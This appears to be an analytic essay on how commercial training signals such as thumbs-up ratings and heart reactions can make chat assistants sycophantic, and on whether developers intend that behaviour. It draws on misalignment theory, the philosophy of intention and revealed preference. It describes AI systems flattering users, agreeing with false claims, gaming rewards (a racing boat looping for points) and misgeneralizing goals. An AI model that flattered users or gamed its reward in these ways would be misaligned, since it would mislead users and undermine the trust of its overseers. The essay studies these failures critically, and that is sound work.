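# Stated and revealed developer intent when commercial incentives shape AI training

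## How one behaviour can be both intended and drift

AI developers train chat assistants partly on evidence of what users like, such as thumbs-up ratings, because people tend to return to products they like. An assistant trained this way can learn to flatter users and agree with them when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. The developer may then say it never intended the flattery, as OpenAI did after updating its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

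A company's disavowal of a behaviour is hard to assess because both its words and its choices are evidence of its aims. Its *stated intent* is what it says it is aiming for in mission statements, published rules of behaviour and public posts. Its *revealed intent* is the set of aims that best explains what it chose to train, measure and release. Where the two differ, a model's flattery can depart from the stated intent while fulfilling the revealed one.

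### How a chat model is made

Developers first train a chat model, a large neural network, to predict the next word in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model most of its knowledge but doesn't teach it to respond like an assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A model that has only been pre-trained names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, executive orders and fragments of web-page metadata. A model that has also gone through the later stages of training gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

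Next, developers fine-tune the model to imitate good responses written by people or by existing models. Reinforcement learning follows. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. A reward signal, also called a training signal, is a score for a response. For a mathematics problem, a program can compute this score by checking the answer. Programs can't check tone or helpfulness this way, so developers ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences.

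Developers combine several signals. OpenAI's list covers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published rules of behaviour), and whether users like them. The simplest way to write such a combination is a weighted sum,

$$R(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r_i$ the score from signal $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. A frank answer that wins on accuracy and loses on user approval can come out ahead of a flattering one or behind it, depending on the weights. OpenAI's post gives no weights.

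Commercial interest can influence training through the choice of signals. A user-approval signal comes from ratings or reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, and an engagement signal comes from usage, such as conversation length or return visits. Neither is inherently bad. OpenAI points out, for example, that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Commercial interest can also influence how signals are weighted, since a developer can include accuracy but give approval more weight. After training, it can affect which model is released. Before a release, OpenAI runs A/B tests, live trials that give some users the new version and compare reactions, and it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If a company trains several candidates and releases the one that users return to most, it selects for whatever brings them back, even if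 training used no engagement signal.

How far companies go in training models for engagement is mostly unknown. Lambert writes that the public literature has barely explored character training, the part of training that shapes a model's personality, and that outsiders need to understand it to know how companies maximise engagement. Lambert thinks that, from an industrial point of view, such methods serve more to capture users' interest than to make models safe.

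Every reward is a stand-in for something harder to measure, and training a model too hard on the stand-in makes it worse at the real thing, which Lambert calls over-optimization. Developers therefore usually add a penalty that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the model before this training, so training increases the reward but rarely to its maximum.

### Ideal, design and revealed specification

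AI safety researchers have a standard vocabulary for systems that do something other than what their makers wanted. It goes back to a 2018 scheme by Ortega and Maini. The *ideal specification* is what the designers want. The *design specification* is what they build in, above all the reward. The *revealed specification* is the objective that best describes how the system behaves. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the terms with a robot that has to move a mug. Its designers want the mug in its new place within a certain time, with nothing broken. They build in a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. What the robot then does in the real world is the revealed specification. (It belongs to the machine, and is easy to confuse with the developer's revealed intent, which belongs to people.)

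In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues give these gaps two familiar names. Outer misalignment is a gap between ideal and design, where the reward is wrong, so a system that scores well does the wrong thing. Rudner and Toner mention a boat in a racing game that earned the most points by looping in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, and never finishing the race. Inner misalignment is a gap between design and behaviour, where the system has learned something else even though the reward is right. In an experiment that Shah and colleagues analyse, an agent was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it despite accumulating penalties.

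Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, classify these failures a little differently. They call the gap between ideal and design misspecification, and define it as a mistake by the designer. They treat inner alignment as a separate problem, in which a learned model is itself an optimiser and its objective may differ from the training objective outside training conditions. But they also count it as misspecification when a designer fails to specify what should happen in unfamiliar conditions. A failure that Shah and colleagues would call inner may therefore count as the designer's mistake under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

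A flattering chatbot could be an example of either outer or inner misalignment. If users press thumbs-up more often for agreement, the approval signal rewards flattery and the misalignment is outer. If the signal rewarded accuracy and the model became agreeable some other way, the misalignment is inner. Telling these apart requires facts about training that outsiders seldom have, and even insiders may be unsure. Shah and colleagues ran into this problem with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store despite training meant to make it harmless. That looks like inner misalignment, but the raters had been told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers. One of InstructGPT's authors guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues did not settle which kind of misalignment it was.

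Both labels assume that the ideal specification is known. This does little harm in a laboratory task, because the people who wrote the task can state what they wanted, but when a company has a product to sell, what it wanted is in dispute. For example, platforms such as Facebook and YouTube built recommendation systems to maximise engagement, and the systems appear to have learned to serve extremist content to some users. Rudner and Toner class this as a gap between ideal and design, because the ideal would "presumably" be engagement without radicalisation. The classification depends on that assumption. If a platform's managers had been willing to accept some radicalisation in exchange for traffic, the gap would be smaller, and the same system producing the same output would be working more or less as designed.

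Kenton and colleagues make the same assumption when they use the word "mistake". They do ask whose wants AI should be aligned with, and their candidates range from a single person to a company to all of humanity. The question also arises within a company, because the staff who write the rules of behaviour, the staff who choose the reward signals and the managers who approve a release may want different things. In that case, "the designer's intention" does not refer to any single intention.

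### Drift needs a baseline

The word "drift" can also assume an answer about intent. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) quotes a definition from information-systems research in which drift consists of "unexpected outcomes" of the way people and systems interact. Under that definition, nothing a developer expected can be drift, so one has to establish what the developer expected before using the term.

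Other researchers measure drift without reference to anyone's expectations. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different moments in training. They ask each checkpoint value-laden questions and estimate the probability that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on a topic. The size of the drift is a subtraction,

$$M_s(t,t')=v_{t'}(T)_s-v_t(T)_s,$$

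where $v_t(T)_s$ is the probability of stance $s$ on topic $T$ at checkpoint $t$. When they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, neutral answers about immigration rose by 0.38. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised neutral answers by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. The researchers chose both datasets themselves, and "drift" in their usage blames nobody. *RADE* (2026) takes the same line with a statistic for successive versions of a deployed system: the probability that the two versions choose different outcomes for the same request. A value above zero is not in itself a failure, since an update may be an improvement.

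Drift, in this sense, is a departure of a model's behaviour from a named baseline, whether or not anyone intended it. If a developer deliberately makes its chatbot warmer than last month's version, the change is both intended and drift from that version.

Drift is the observed rate of a behaviour minus a baseline rate, so its size depends on the baseline chosen. In an invented example, testers present a chatbot with users' false claims, and it agrees with 45% of them. The baseline could be the 5% that the developer's written rule allows, the 20% that the previous version agreed with, or the 50% that a model would agree with if it maximised the approval reward with nothing holding it back.

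| Baseline | Baseline rate | Observed rate | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | 5% | 45% | +40 points |
| Previous version | 20% | 45% | +25 points |
| Maximum of the approval reward | 50% | 45% | −5 points |

If the written rule is the ideal specification and the reward maximum stands in for the design specification, the 40 points split in two:

$$45-5=(50-5)+(45-50).$$

The outer gap is +45 points and the inner gap is −5. The reward was badly wrong, and training stopped slightly short of what it favoured, much as one would expect given the penalty for leaving the starting model and the pull of other signals. Now suppose the developer wanted approval and was content with whatever rate of false agreement came with it. Only the assumption about the developer's aim has changed, but the ideal is now near 50%, the outer gap closes, and the chatbot falls just short of the ideal.

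That sum doesn't include the previous version's 20%. A 25-point rise is good evidence that the update changed something, but the old rate may have been a fault or a compromise. The net figure also doesn't show how many answers changed. If the rate rose from 20% to 45%, the chatbot could have reversed itself on only 25% of the claims, or on as many as 65% if it corrected every falsehood the old version had let pass and agreed with an entirely different set. *RADE*'s statistic would distinguish these cases.

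Real baselines are messier than these. The 5% is the most artificial number, because OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, discourages sycophancy without setting a quota. Nobody can work out the reward maximum without the reward signals. A previous version can also be hard to identify, since a provider may change how it serves a model while keeping the name (Facchini's "version drift") or put a different model behind the name ("product drift"). Facchini had language models decide on investments in fictitious startups and repeated the test a year later. The one model still available under its old identifier still preferred founders from elite universities, but the preference was about four fifths of its original size. A baseline therefore needs a version and a date, not just a product name.

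### What hangs on the answer

What a developer should fix depends on the choice of baseline. If the reward is sound but the model has learned something else, the developer should improve the training process, for instance by using more varied training situations, as Shah and colleagues suggest. They add that a developer should first make sure the scoring function is good. For example, if the invented chatbot's team blamed its 45% rate on imperfect training and made the model follow the reward more faithfully, the rate would rise to 50%.

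In 2026, OpenAI traced its models' habit of bringing up goblins and gremlins to a faulty reward. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors, and that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the signal and filtered its training data, though GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. This was an easy case because nobody has suggested a business purpose for the goblins, so there was no doubt about what OpenAI wanted. Flattery is harder because it can earn the ratings a developer wants. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant advances in minimising sycophancy. According to *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary that quotes the card, OpenAI scored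 responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. That fix changes the goal of training, and how long it lasts depends on how much weight the developer keeps giving the sycophancy score relative to approval.

Responsibility also depends on the diagnosis. A developer that wanted 5% but picked a poor proxy can be accused of carelessness, while one that wanted approval above almost everything else can be criticised for that decision. Rudner and Toner allow for the second case when they note that a well-specified system can still do harm because its designer is malicious or indifferent. On a view that Facchini takes from earlier work on accountability, the developer is responsible in either case, even if nobody can trace how the system reaches its outputs. Businesses that build on someone else's model answer for behaviour that the provider can change without them.

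The baseline used to judge later versions also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses the earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking as its main baseline. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* measures one update against two baselines. It compares the 3 October 2025 version with the 15 August version, and it reports a 65–80% cut in responses that fall short of the company's "desired behavior". Comparison with a predecessor is easier, but it is safe only if the predecessor was acceptable. Suppose the successor to the invented chatbot agrees with 30% of false claims. Its developer could truthfully announce a fall of 15 points, although the new model would still agree more often than the version before last, and six times as often as the written rule allows.

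## What it takes to intend a result

A developer that trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings may aim to raise approval without ever mentioning flattery. Whether it intended the flattery depends partly on how we describe what it did. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and, with the same blow, struck his father unintentionally. "Raising approval ratings" and "flattering users" can likewise describe the same change to a model, and a developer may have intended that change only as a way of raising ratings.

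Anscombe finds the relevant descriptions by asking "Why?". In her best-known example, a man moves his arm to pump water, and he pumps to refill a house's supply. The water is poisoned. If he wants to kill the people in the house, his answers will include poisoning them, so he poisons them intentionally. If he knows about the poison but pumps only to do his job and get paid, then by Anscombe's criteria he intentionally refills the supply but doesn't intentionally poison anyone. Few people would think him innocent, though. Similarly, a judge could find that a developer didn't intend flattery and still blame the developer for it.

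People can give false answers to "Why?", but Anscombe offers a way to check them. Someone who does one thing in order to bring about another has to reconsider on learning that it won't work. Suppose a chatbot team added a thumbs-up signal only to bring users back. If an analyst shows that the signal won't do this, the team has to change its plan or find another reason for it. If the analyst shows instead that the signal won't make the chatbot more flattering, the team can carry on as before.

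### Three marks of an intention

Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans, which gives anyone judging intent more to look for. Someone who intends a result, unlike someone who merely expects it, works out how to achieve it, rules out conflicting plans, and monitors progress and adjusts to secure it.

Bratman compares two imaginary pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to kill the children inside and so terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that the blast will also kill the children in the school next door. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children. He can't also order a troop movement that would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school, and if the children survive he has to try again. Strategic Bomber doesn't have to work out how to kill them, and his plan would work just as well if the school were empty that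 day.

Intending a result is not quite the same as bringing it about intentionally. In a passage quoted in Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Bratman does not deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally. Bratman had already argued in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that people's concern with responsibility can affect which actions they call intentional, and that this need not distort their account of what the person was planning. Two judges could therefore fully agree about a company's plans but disagree about whether it flattered users intentionally. The question about plans is easier to settle with evidence.

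A company has no mind, so its ability to plan anything also needs explaining. Peter French, in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979), explains it by the company's internal decision structure, which is its lines of authority and its rules for what counts as a company decision. When staff make a decision by those rules and in line with company policy, the company has an intention, whatever each of them privately wanted. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), show that a group's position can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose three managers think an update should go out only if its ratings gain is real and its flattery is tolerable. One believes both conditions are met, another believes only the first is, and the third believes only the second is. In a direct vote, they would reject the update by two to one. If they vote on each condition separately, both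 pass by two to one, so the company accepts the flattery and releases the update even though two of the three managers oppose the release.

Bratman's marks can be applied to a company by asking what its staff did or would have done. The invented chatbot from the previous section agreed with 45% of users' false claims, up from 20% before an update. Suppose its developer's staff looked for training signals that would bring users back, turned down a candidate model because fewer people returned to it, and went back to work whenever return visits stalled. That would be strong evidence that the company intended to increase return visits. To test whether it also intended flattery, one would ask whether staff looked for ways to make the chatbot more flattering, rejected a change because it would reduce flattery, or would have acted if agreement with false claims had stayed at 20%. They probably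 wouldn't have acted as long as return visits rose anyway.

If flattery is what brings users back, return visits will stall when flattery does, and staff trying to revive return visits will increase flattery without having it in mind. To separate an intention to flatter from an intention to bring users back, we have to hold return visits fixed and ask whether anyone at the company would have been disappointed if just as many users had come back to a chatbot that corrected them. If staff rejected a candidate model because it lost users, and knew it lost them because it flattered them less, they were protecting flattery as a means of keeping users.

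A company's efforts to reduce flattery do not settle what it intended either. Bratman imagines a skilled player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the machines are linked and will shut down if both targets are about to be hit. Trying for both still makes sense because each target is hard to hit, and trying for both improves the chance of hitting one. Similarly, a developer can try to raise approval and reduce flattery while unsure of succeeding at either and aware that the two goals may conflict. An anti-flattery project is evidence that someone at the company wanted less flattery. Finding out which goal took priority requires looking at what the company did when it couldn't achieve both.

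### Means or side effect?

The difference between the two pilots matters morally under the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers often trace to Thomas Aquinas. Di Nucci quotes a 1949 version with four conditions for doing something that will have both a good and a bad effect. The act must be good or neutral in itself. The person must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a sufficiently serious reason for allowing it. Strategic Bomber may satisfy all four, but Terror Bomber can't, because the deaths are his means of spreading terror. Training a chatbot on ratings isn't wrong in itself, so the developer's case depends mostly on whether flattery is the means of raising the ratings and whether the gain justifies it.

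It is hard to say what counts as a means. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that Terror Bomber doesn't need dead civilians, only civilians who look dead. A developer could similarly claim that it needed only the thumbs-ups, and that the flattery was incidental. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, replies that something has to produce the appearance of death, and Terror Bomber chose killing when he could have tried holograms.

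Delaney finds another case, from the philosopher Mark Johnston, harder. An enemy in an impregnable fortress can see only whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets, and will surrender if they have. The deaths contribute nothing to the surrender, yet it seems absurd to call them a side effect. Following Philippa Foot, Delaney suggests that some effects are too close to a person's means for the person to intend one without the other. If trapped safe-crackers dismember a fat man who is blocking their air supply, they can't say that they never intended to kill him. This is known as the closeness problem. Some effects are clearly too close to a person's means to separate from them, but Delaney knows of no precise and useful standard for deciding which ones.

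There is a good argument that flattery is a means to higher ratings. Training raises ratings by changing the model's responses. If users reward the new responses because they are more flattering, flattery produces the higher ratings, much as killing produces the appearance of death in Bennett's example. Delaney notes that the usual test of whether part of a plan is a means is whether it helps to cause the end. The developer also had alternatives, such as giving accuracy more weight.

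The opposing argument is that a cause of a result need not be part of anyone's plan for achieving it. The developer planned to produce responses that users liked, and training produced flattery without anyone choosing it. The plan would have worked just as well if users had rewarded clear explanations. Flattery is also not close to approval in Foot's sense, because users often press thumbs-up when an answer is correct, whereas dismembering a man always kills him.

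The side-effect argument is the better one while the developer doesn't know why its ratings are rising, but it becomes much weaker once the developer finds out. If the developer knows the gain comes from flattery and keeps the update for that gain, flattery is part of its plan.

Di Nucci's objection to the bomber example applies to the many developers who will know something in between. Suppose both pilots believe that destroying the plant would weaken the enemy, that killing the children would too, and that they can't do one without the other. They have the same beliefs and the same goal, so it is unclear why one intends the deaths and the other does not. Similarly, a developer may believe that better answers and flattery both raise ratings, and that training on ratings will produce some of each. If it never distinguished between the two in its plans, we can say only that it intended to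 raise ratings and was prepared for some of the rise to come from flattery.

Being prepared to do something is also different from doing it. Bratman allows that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only option. Similarly, a developer whose product succeeded by being useful might have resorted to flattery if usefulness had failed. That willingness would reflect badly on the developer, but it wouldn't make flattery part of the plan it followed.

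### Is a system's purpose what it does?

The British management consultant Stafford Beer thought people should pay less attention to plans. He coined the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", and held that there was no point in calling something a system's purpose if the system constantly failed to do it. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), he describes waiting for a car company to move spare parts between its repair shops. The company may have wanted to avoid tying up money in parts, but to Beer, as a customer, it was a system for not supplying them. By Beer's slogan, the purpose of a chatbot that flatters its users is to flatter them, even if its developer denies it.

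The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the slogan in *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does* (2025). If it were true, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. But the hospital is trying to cure everyone and often fails, and the emissions are a side effect of moving people around.

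Many readers defended the weaker claim that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, a follow-up named after the slogan's initials, Alexander agrees. But systems also fail because problems are hard or because the people involved want different things, and the slogan excludes those explanations. One commenter adds that asking who benefits works better for a single act by one person than for hundreds of people cooperating imperfectly over many years. A company's profit from flattery is therefore only weak evidence that the company wanted flattery.

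Beer's slogan works as a definition of a system's revealed specification, which describes only behaviour and not anyone's wishes. It is also useful against people who defend a failing system by restating its purpose. Another of Alexander's commenters points out that consultants like Beer often meet such clients, and argues that anyone who keeps a system running with known results has tacitly accepted those results. That seems right, but accepting a result doesn't make it the system's purpose. New York knows that its buses produce emissions, but it runs them to provide transport.

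Alexander judges a claim about purpose by whether it helps to predict behaviour. Iran's intelligence agency has repeatedly failed to stop Israeli infiltration, but someone who assumes that it is trying to will correctly expect it to question security staff and intercept messages. The same test applies to a chatbot developer. A developer that wants flattery for its own sake will resist a fix that removes flattery and leaves return visits unchanged, whereas one that wants return visits will welcome that fix but hesitate over a fix that drives users away.

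### How people judge intent

Delaney warns against "backsolving", which means deciding first whether an action was wrong and then classifying its effects as intended or merely foreseen to fit that verdict. Most people seem to do something similar when they use the word "intentionally". In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) randomly assigned 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two versions of a short story. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other version replaces "harm" with "help".

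The chairman is equally indifferent in both stories, but 82% of those who read about harm said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about help said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern, 77% against 30%, among 42 people who read about a lieutenant sending soldiers into or out of the line of fire. Across both experiments, participants' ratings averaged 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good.

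Later work has mostly confirmed this result, known as the Knobe effect. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) found a standardised effect of 1.75, compared with 1.45 in the original, according to FORRT's replication record. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) put the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. 90.5% called the harm intentional, and 7.5% called the help intentional. The effect may not be universal. A study of 416 Iranian students, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Measuring the replicability of the Knobe effect"), did not find the asymmetry in any of its scenarios, though only 26 students read each one.

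Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think that "intentionally" is partly a moral term, so the participants are using it correctly. Others think that participants read additional attitudes into the chairman or simply make a mistake. Whichever explanation is right, the result matters for judging AI companies, because the chairman is in much the same position as a developer who is told that an update will raise usage and also make the model more flattering. Most people who think flattery is bad will probably say that the developer made the model more flattering intentionally, even if the developer was indifferent to flattery.

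One way to guard against this is to imagine a good side effect with the same evidence behind it. Suppose training on approval had made the chatbot kinder to bereaved users, and the developer had expected this but not cared. If we wouldn't say the developer was aiming at kindness, we shouldn't say, on the same evidence, that it was aiming at flattery. It may still be fair to blame people for harms they didn't aim at but were willing to cause.

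Chatbot users disagree about whether developers intend sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, all from the second half of 2025. Some users described sycophancy as a by-product of training, because human raters score responses higher when the responses agree with them. Many called it a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged and attract subscribers. Others blamed users, whose preferences the chatbot mirrors. By a rough keyword count, the training explanation appeared in about 0.05% of the discussion. Noshin and colleagues give no comparable figure for the business explanation, so one can't tell how much more common it was. They also warn that Reddit users tend to be young, Western and comfortable with technology.

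The training and business explanations are compatible, because a company can choose a training signal for business reasons and get flattery as a by-product. Most of these users were guessing at plans they couldn't see, but one quoted what they said were OpenAI's standing instructions to GPT-4o, which included matching the user's "vibe" and tone. Such an instruction, if genuine, is better evidence of intent than the behaviour alone, because someone chose to write it. Anscombe's point still applies, because whoever wrote the instruction intended the model to match users' tone but may not have intended it to agree with them.

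### Aimed at, accepted or unforeseen

A judge can sort the results of a training decision into three groups. (Courts use finer grades of intent.)

A developer *aimed at* a result if it wanted the result for its own sake or as a means to something else. The best evidence is Bratman's marks: staff worked out how to get the result, rejected options that would have prevented it, and would have tried again if they had failed. For the invented chatbot, a memo proposing that it agree with users more to increase return visits would be enough to show that the developer aimed at agreement. If the memo made clear that this included agreeing with false claims, it would show that the developer aimed at that too.

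A developer *accepted* a result if it foresaw the result and went ahead, but would have been content without it. The term covers different attitudes. Strategic Bomber worries a great deal about the children but decides that destroying the plant matters more, while Knobe's chairman doesn't care about the environment at all. The term also covers developers who expected some flattery without knowing how much. If the team behind the invented chatbot expected agreement with false claims to rise from 20% to 25%, it accepted a rise of 5 points, but we would need more evidence to say that it accepted the full 25 points.

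A result was *unforeseen* if the developer didn't expect it, but that alone does not excuse the developer. According to a guide to Anscombe from the University of Notre Dame, before holding someone responsible for an action under a particular description, we should ask whether they knew, or should have known, that the description was true. A developer that never tested for flattery may have been careless, particularly if flattery was a well-known result of training on ratings. Anyone judging the developer has to rely on what was known at the time, since results tend to look more predictable afterwards.

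These verdicts apply to particular results, so one update can receive all three. Its developer may have aimed for higher ratings, accepted that the chatbot would compliment users more, and failed to foresee that it would endorse a disastrous business plan. A verdict can also change over time. If the developer learns about the bad advice after release and leaves the update in place, it has accepted any further bad advice it expects the chatbot to give.

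## What the choice of a training signal shows

A company that trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings has chosen those ratings over other signals, and economists have a method for inferring aims from choices. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of utility, the satisfaction that people supposedly maximise, because nobody seemed able to measure it. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, explains that Samuelson hoped to derive economists' claims about demand from observable choices alone. Economists now use his approach, called revealed preference, for almost the opposite purpose, which is to infer a person's preferences from some choices and predict others.

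The simplest version of the inference is that someone who picks X when Y is available considers X at least as good as Y. The choices also have to be consistent. One common condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a person who picks X when Y is available never rejects X in favor of Y.

Sensible people break this rule. In the encyclopedia's example, a polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the fruit basket but would take it if there were also an orange. Her choices look inconsistent until one knows about her manners. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The other options matter for a chatbot developer too. Using thumbs-up ratings reveals little about a developer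 that had no other large source of user feedback, but much more about one that turned down a good measure of accuracy.

In a passage from "Rational Fools" (1977), which the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes, Sen also objects that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to cover interests, welfare, ideas of what should be done and actual choices. Someone with no use for these distinctions, he writes, "must be a bit of a fool". Companies need the distinctions too, because staff may sincerely think that a chatbot should correct its users and still choose a training signal that teaches it not to.

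The most serious problem is that a choice can rest on a false belief. Beck borrows the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will be bad at predicting what Sam eats next. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, likewise holds that preferences determine choices only in conjunction with beliefs. A developer can make a similar mistake by choosing thumbs-up ratings as a training signal in the belief that users reward useful answers.

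### Wanting flattery or misreading the ratings

Watching the developer for longer may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour cannot separate what it wants from the mistakes it makes in pursuing it. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which captures what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the agent's biases and false beliefs. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy, meaning what it does in every situation, then an explanation of the agent is any pair that satisfies

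$$p(R)=\pi.$$

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to $\pi$, namely one that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it is given. So any behaviour is compatible with any aim, given a suitable account of the agent's errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior doesn't help identify what the agent wants, at least if one measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the explanation in a reasonable programming language. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be, such as that the agent wants nothing and simply acts as it does, or that it wants to perform exactly the actions it performs. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of similar length, in which the agent wants the reverse but plans so badly that it always gets the opposite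 of what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify so many human biases.

OpenAI added a thumbs-up signal when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Taken alone, a choice like that fits several developers:

| What the developer wants | What it believes |
|---|---|
| Flattery, because it brings users back | Users reward flattery |
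| Useful answers | Users reward useful answers |
| Useful answers that people also enjoy | Users reward some flattery, but other signals will keep it in check |
| Users to leave | Users leave chatbots they approve of |

Observation doesn't rule out the last of these, though nobody would take it seriously. People reject it because they assume that companies want customers and know roughly how to get them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and think people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Anyone judging a developer also needs some of these assumptions, and should state them because they are open to challenge. For example, it is reasonable to assume that staff read their own test results and that technical documents written before a scandal are mostly sincere.

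Telling the first three developers apart is more practical, because they differ in their beliefs, which staff sometimes write down. A developer's records of why it chose a signal, and of what it learned about that signal before using it, are therefore better evidence of its intent than the choice itself.

### Why Meta's engineers chose hearts

Meta has published an unusually full record of this kind about its chatbot, Meta AI. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how they trained versions of the chatbot to earn more "Love Reactions", the heart emojis users can attach to a response. They argue that the expert annotators who usually rate a model's responses follow researchers' guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities.

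Besides hearts, Han and colleagues mention several other signals they could have used, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. They say they chose hearts because there were enough of them, their meaning was clear, and they correlated with long-term satisfaction. They name retention and engagement as examples of measures of long-term satisfaction.

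To check the correlation, they compared users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were active between 8 and 14 days later. They controlled for several other differences, such as how many prompts a user sent on the first day. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's heart ratio went with 8% higher odds of being retained. The same rise went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 20% of users normally stayed, 8% higher odds would mean that about 21.3% did.

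This correlation supported choosing hearts over thumbs-up, but it was weak evidence that doing so would raise retention much. Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of responses. If the heart ratio is the share of responses that a user hearts, the most successful version in the experiment raised it by only 0.028 percentage points. At the rate above, that would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%, and only if hearts caused people to stay, which the regression can't show. Han and colleagues also don't report retention results for the finished versions.

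Han and colleagues treat return visits as evidence of satisfaction, which makes it hard to tell whether they wanted satisfied users or returning ones. A developer that cared only about satisfaction might have checked the hearts against something else, such as a survey of whether the answers had helped. Han and colleagues also list retention, along with engagement and trust, among the things they hope to optimise for directly in future, and they explain that long-term signals like retention are harder to model. This suggests that they valued retention and used hearts partly as a convenient substitute for it.

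They also chose hearts because, in the examples they read, hearts tended to go to encouraging and positive responses. A judge can learn more about the chatbot's eventual behaviour from this reason than from the other one.

### What they knew about the signal

Han and colleagues next trained a reward model, which they call P[Love], to predict the probability that a response will receive a heart. They used a million examples from real conversations, each with up to ten turns of history, and raised the share of hearted responses from 0.1% to 10% to give the model enough of them to learn from. When tested on pairs of responses from new conversations, one with a heart and one without, the model scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time.

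The P[Love] score was even better at comparing whole chatbots. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's model, the average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts Meta saw when it tested those versions on users. Han and colleagues point out that a developer could use the score to block any release that would earn fewer hearts, provided the developer also checked helpfulness, factuality and safety.

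Han and colleagues also found that P[Love] was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and concluded that it would probably be useful only for improving tone or style. It often gave its highest scores to emotional, empathetic messages and farewells. It sometimes gave the chatbot a lower score for rightly refusing a request, because users seldom react to a refusal with a heart. They tried to filter out the examples that caused this, with little success, and decided to rely on a separate safety reward instead.

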